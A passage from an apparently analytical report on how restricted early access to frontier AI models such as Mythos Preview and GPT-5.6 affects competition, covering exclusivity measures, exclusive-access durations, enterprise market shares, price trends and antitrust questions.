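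The proof of this result includes the business that excluded firms lose to the supplier's app, but leaves out an important cost, the money the supplier gives up by refusing to sell them the better model. OpenAI evidently thought this cost was real, since it objected publicly when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers.

The paper's numbers are also unreliable. Besanson offers them only as rough comparisons, but some do not match the paper's formula. For example, the paper puts the gap between the service Google gives its own apps and the service it gives rivals at 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the values listed for Google, the formula gives at most about 0.08, even if Google lost no API revenue. The theory is more useful for identifying what to measure than for ranking companies.

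### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 paying customers and gives 20 of them access to its best model. The other 980 do not have access, so κ = 980 / 1,000 = 0.98.

The tier gap can be calculated from ExploitBench scores. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) gives scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best public model. The gap is (57.2 − 38.1) / 57.2, or about 0.33. Besanson multiplies the two measures and suggests that regulators look more closely if the result exceeds 0.2 and the developer has not been open about its reasons.

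| Customers with access, out of 1,000 | κ | Best public score | τ | τ × κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 | 38.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 38.1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 50.0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 57.2 | 0 | 0 |

Once a public model catches up, it no longer matters how few customers have the restricted one.

These figures describe a single day, but the partners' advantage also depends on how long the gap lasts. We can roughly account for time by multiplying the gap by its length in months. A gap that stays at 0.33 for three months gives 1.0, one that shrinks steadily from 0.33 to zero over the same period gives 0.5, and one that stays at 0.33 for only 13 days gives about 0.14. Partners may keep some benefits after the gap closes, because the flaws they fixed stay fixed and the customers they won may not leave.

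Exclusivity, κ, is harder to interpret. Besanson sets it at 0.95 for Project Glasswing, counting about 12 partners, but also reports that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, which would put κ above 0.9999. On that basis, κ would have stayed above 0.999 even after June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations on top of roughly 50. Yet the expansion could have mattered a great deal to a company that gained access while its competitors did not. Calculating κ separately for each market would be more useful. If two of the five companies selling a certain kind of security software have access, κ for that market is 0.6.

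### How long the exclusive periods lasted

| Model | First users | Time before the public had the model or a near equal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | 93 days, from 7 April to 9 July |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 customers | 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Members of OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme | A matter of days, according to OpenAI's plan at launch |

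The Mythos Preview period ended when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. By OpenAI's own ExploitBench results, the release narrowed the gap between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's best public model from 0.35 to about 0.01. OpenAI's scores are higher than the ones Mosk cites, presumably because the test conditions differed. Glasswing partners could have moved to Mythos 5 by then, but it was only 0.06 ahead of Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6.

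A rival thus closed most of the measured gap about three months before Anthropic let individuals apply for Mythos models in October. Besanson's theory has only one supplier, so it excludes this possibility. When several developers are near the frontier, a company that withholds a model can expect its partners' advantage to last only until a competitor catches up and sells a comparable model.

Ninety-three days may understate the advantage. Mosk says launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. Sol also has filters that block much hacking work, so an excluded security company might not be able to use Sol's full ability. The testing company Irregular rated Sol only equal to or slightly better than GPT-5.5 at hacking, which would mean a large gap remained.

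GPT-5.6 also led the model it replaced by about 0.35, but its roughly 20 preview customers had exclusive access for only a seventh as long. Besanson's threshold of 0.2 would flag both restrictions equally.

### Whether partners gained on excluded competitors

Some Glasswing partners competed directly with companies that had no access. Writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Madhavi Singh points out that CrowdStrike was a partner while smaller security companies were not. Google could repair its browser before rival browser makers had the same chance. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners.

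Anthropic does not run a bank or make a browser, so it had little to gain directly from these advantages. It also gave access to Google, one of its main competitors in AI, which would be a strange choice if it wanted to weaken its rivals. Besanson's theory fits coding tools better, because Anthropic's Claude Code competes with products built on Anthropic's API. Besanson found no public evidence, as of April, that Anthropic gave those products worse service.

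Anthropic at first limited what partners could share, but later let them warn others who might have similar vulnerabilities, according to Babu in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. A company without access to the model could therefore learn of some flaws, but only if a partner chose to tell it.

Mosk provides the best evidence of how much access helped. The study compares 13 large American partners with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms had already barred. The partners more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed relative to the Chinese companies, an increase of about 36 per company per month, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change, so much of that fall could reflect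 the larger total.

Companies without access also got some help, because independent researchers who earn rewards for reporting software flaws moved away from the partners' code. Those who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

Mosk's comparison has limits, because Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules and the check against large non-Chinese companies ends in May. The study also measures security work, not sales, so it doesn't show whether customers notice when a company fixes more flaws or whether the company wins more of them.

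To find out whether access helps security companies keep and win customers, someone would have to compare contract renewals and new customers at similar companies with and without it. Outsiders cannot tell which companies to compare because Anthropic has not named most of the roughly 200 organisations in the programme or said which applicants it rejected.

### Whether a secret review protects the leaders

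The White House's unpublished review framework raises a similar concern about competition between AI developers. In September, more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish it. Stan reported that they argued secrecy entrenches the largest developers while everyone else has to work without knowing what the framework says.

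Nolan reports that smaller developers also fear buyers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The framework leaves out open-weight models, and their developers are unsure whether they could voluntarily submit one for review. A hospital might choose a reviewed model over an equally good unreviewed one to be safe. Developers can already advertise a review, as OpenAI's president did with GPT-6 Astra.

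Others say that exempting open-weight models from review helps companies trying to catch up. If the leader waits the full 30 days for a review and a challenger 90 days behind does not, the gap between the models customers can buy shrinks to 60 days.

Neither effect looks large so far. The only public delay that the government clearly requested lasted 13 days, and no small developer seems to have publicly identified a sale it lost because its model had not been through review.

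The secrecy probably most harms companies that are building closed models near the frontier and have never seen the framework. They may have to go through the same review as OpenAI, but they are less able to plan for it.

### Market shares, entry and prices

Businesses spend most of their money on a few model suppliers. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) gives these shares of what businesses spend on model APIs:

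| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All three | 88% | 95% |

Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' market shares. For these three companies, the sum rose from 2,770 to 4,067. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic. An earlier survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI's share of business spending on models at about 56%. That survey covered 100 executives at very large companies, and a16z is an investor in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Each firm's survey therefore ranked one of its own investments first. The surveys also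 differ in timing and in whom they cover, so they cannot establish which company leads, but both found that a few suppliers get most of the spending.

The market looks more concentrated when measured by spending than by usage. Menlo Ventures found that open models accounted for 4% of spending but 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier. Open models are cheap to run, so a company can use them heavily without spending much.

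The payments company Ramp can see which AI suppliers its business customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of these customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. Only 56.8% paid any AI supplier, so at least 28.6% paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. These businesses, about half of all those that bought AI, would already have an account with another supplier if one cut them off.

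SpaceXAI's share rose by 2.2 percentage points in a month, which suggests that a well-funded challenger can still win customers quickly. But *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that Ramp's sample covers only American businesses, more than 85,000 of them, and counts any payment, however small. Kharazian reports that spending is very uneven, with 1% of businesses providing 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from business customers.

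Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the company's prospectus, as cited in 许's *AI交易裂缝扩大*. Customers that large can bargain, and Anthropic would lose a lot if poor service or limited access drove them away.

Prices have fallen quickly, which would be unexpected if suppliers faced little competition. The average price businesses paid per token fell 41% between March and early September, according to Ramp data in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Kharazian found a further 21% drop in a single month that autumn. Some of the decline may come from customers moving to cheaper models, but Anthropic also charges 20% less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.

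Open-weight models may be putting pressure on prices. 许 reports that OpenAI cut the prices of GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra by up to 80% within three days of the release of Kimi K3's weights. The timing suggests a response to K3, although OpenAI may have planned the cuts anyway.

Analysts disagree about how easily customers can switch AI providers. Ramp's *2026 summer spending benchmarks* (2026) calls AI a category where "switching is cheap and loyalty is thin." PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within 6 to 12 months but switching costs persist, because large customers have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software. Both could be right, since an office can easily replace a chatbot subscription, while a bank whose programmers depend on Claude Code would have to rebuild and recheck much of its process for testing and releasing software.

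The restrictions probably did not cause Anthropic's rise. The company had already quadrupled its share of Ramp's customers in the year to April 2026, when it overtook OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. The published shares also combine public and restricted models, so they do not measure the value of early access.

### Competition law and the safety exception

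Besanson accepts that a restriction can benefit society even if it also gives the supplier market power. If an unrestricted release would cause damage worth E, and the restriction prevents a fraction G of it, then the benefit is E × G. The restriction is worthwhile if this exceeds the harm to competition. Nobody can measure E or G well for Mythos Preview, so Besanson proposes three conditions that a regulator could check:

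- The developer publishes its reasons for limiting access.
- It includes everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and does not leave out competitors for commercial reasons.
- It publishes the technical conditions for a wider release and reviews them regularly.

Besanson judged that Project Glasswing met these conditions in April, because Anthropic had explained its purpose, included rivals and promised a broad release once safeguards were ready. That judgement seems generous on the second condition, since Singh notes that Meta and Oracle were missing and that nobody outside Anthropic knew how it had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. The government's trusted-partner process meets the conditions less well, because officials have published neither criteria nor a list of partners.

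Singh argues that Glasswing might also break section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. Large companies were sharing technical information privately, and their competitors could not get the same model. A court would probably ask whether the partners had agreed among themselves to exclude others. The public record suggests that Anthropic chose the partners itself, and US law generally gives a single company much more freedom to choose its customers than it gives a group of competitors.

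American and European authorities are scrutinising AI developers, but mostly for reasons other than restricted access. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others over possible dangers to consumers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also expect EU inquiries following incidents they disclosed in the summer, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (4 December 2026). The closest known step on access is a consultation on new guidance for collaborations between competitors, which the FTC and the US Justice Department opened in February. It began before Glasswing and covers all industries.

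Singh suggests that developers ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. The department could limit how long partners have exclusive access to a model and stop them from using it to improve their commercial products. It issued such letters faster than usual during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate. Besanson estimates that an ordinary antitrust case takes five to ten years, so a court would rule long after a restriction like those of 2026 had ended.
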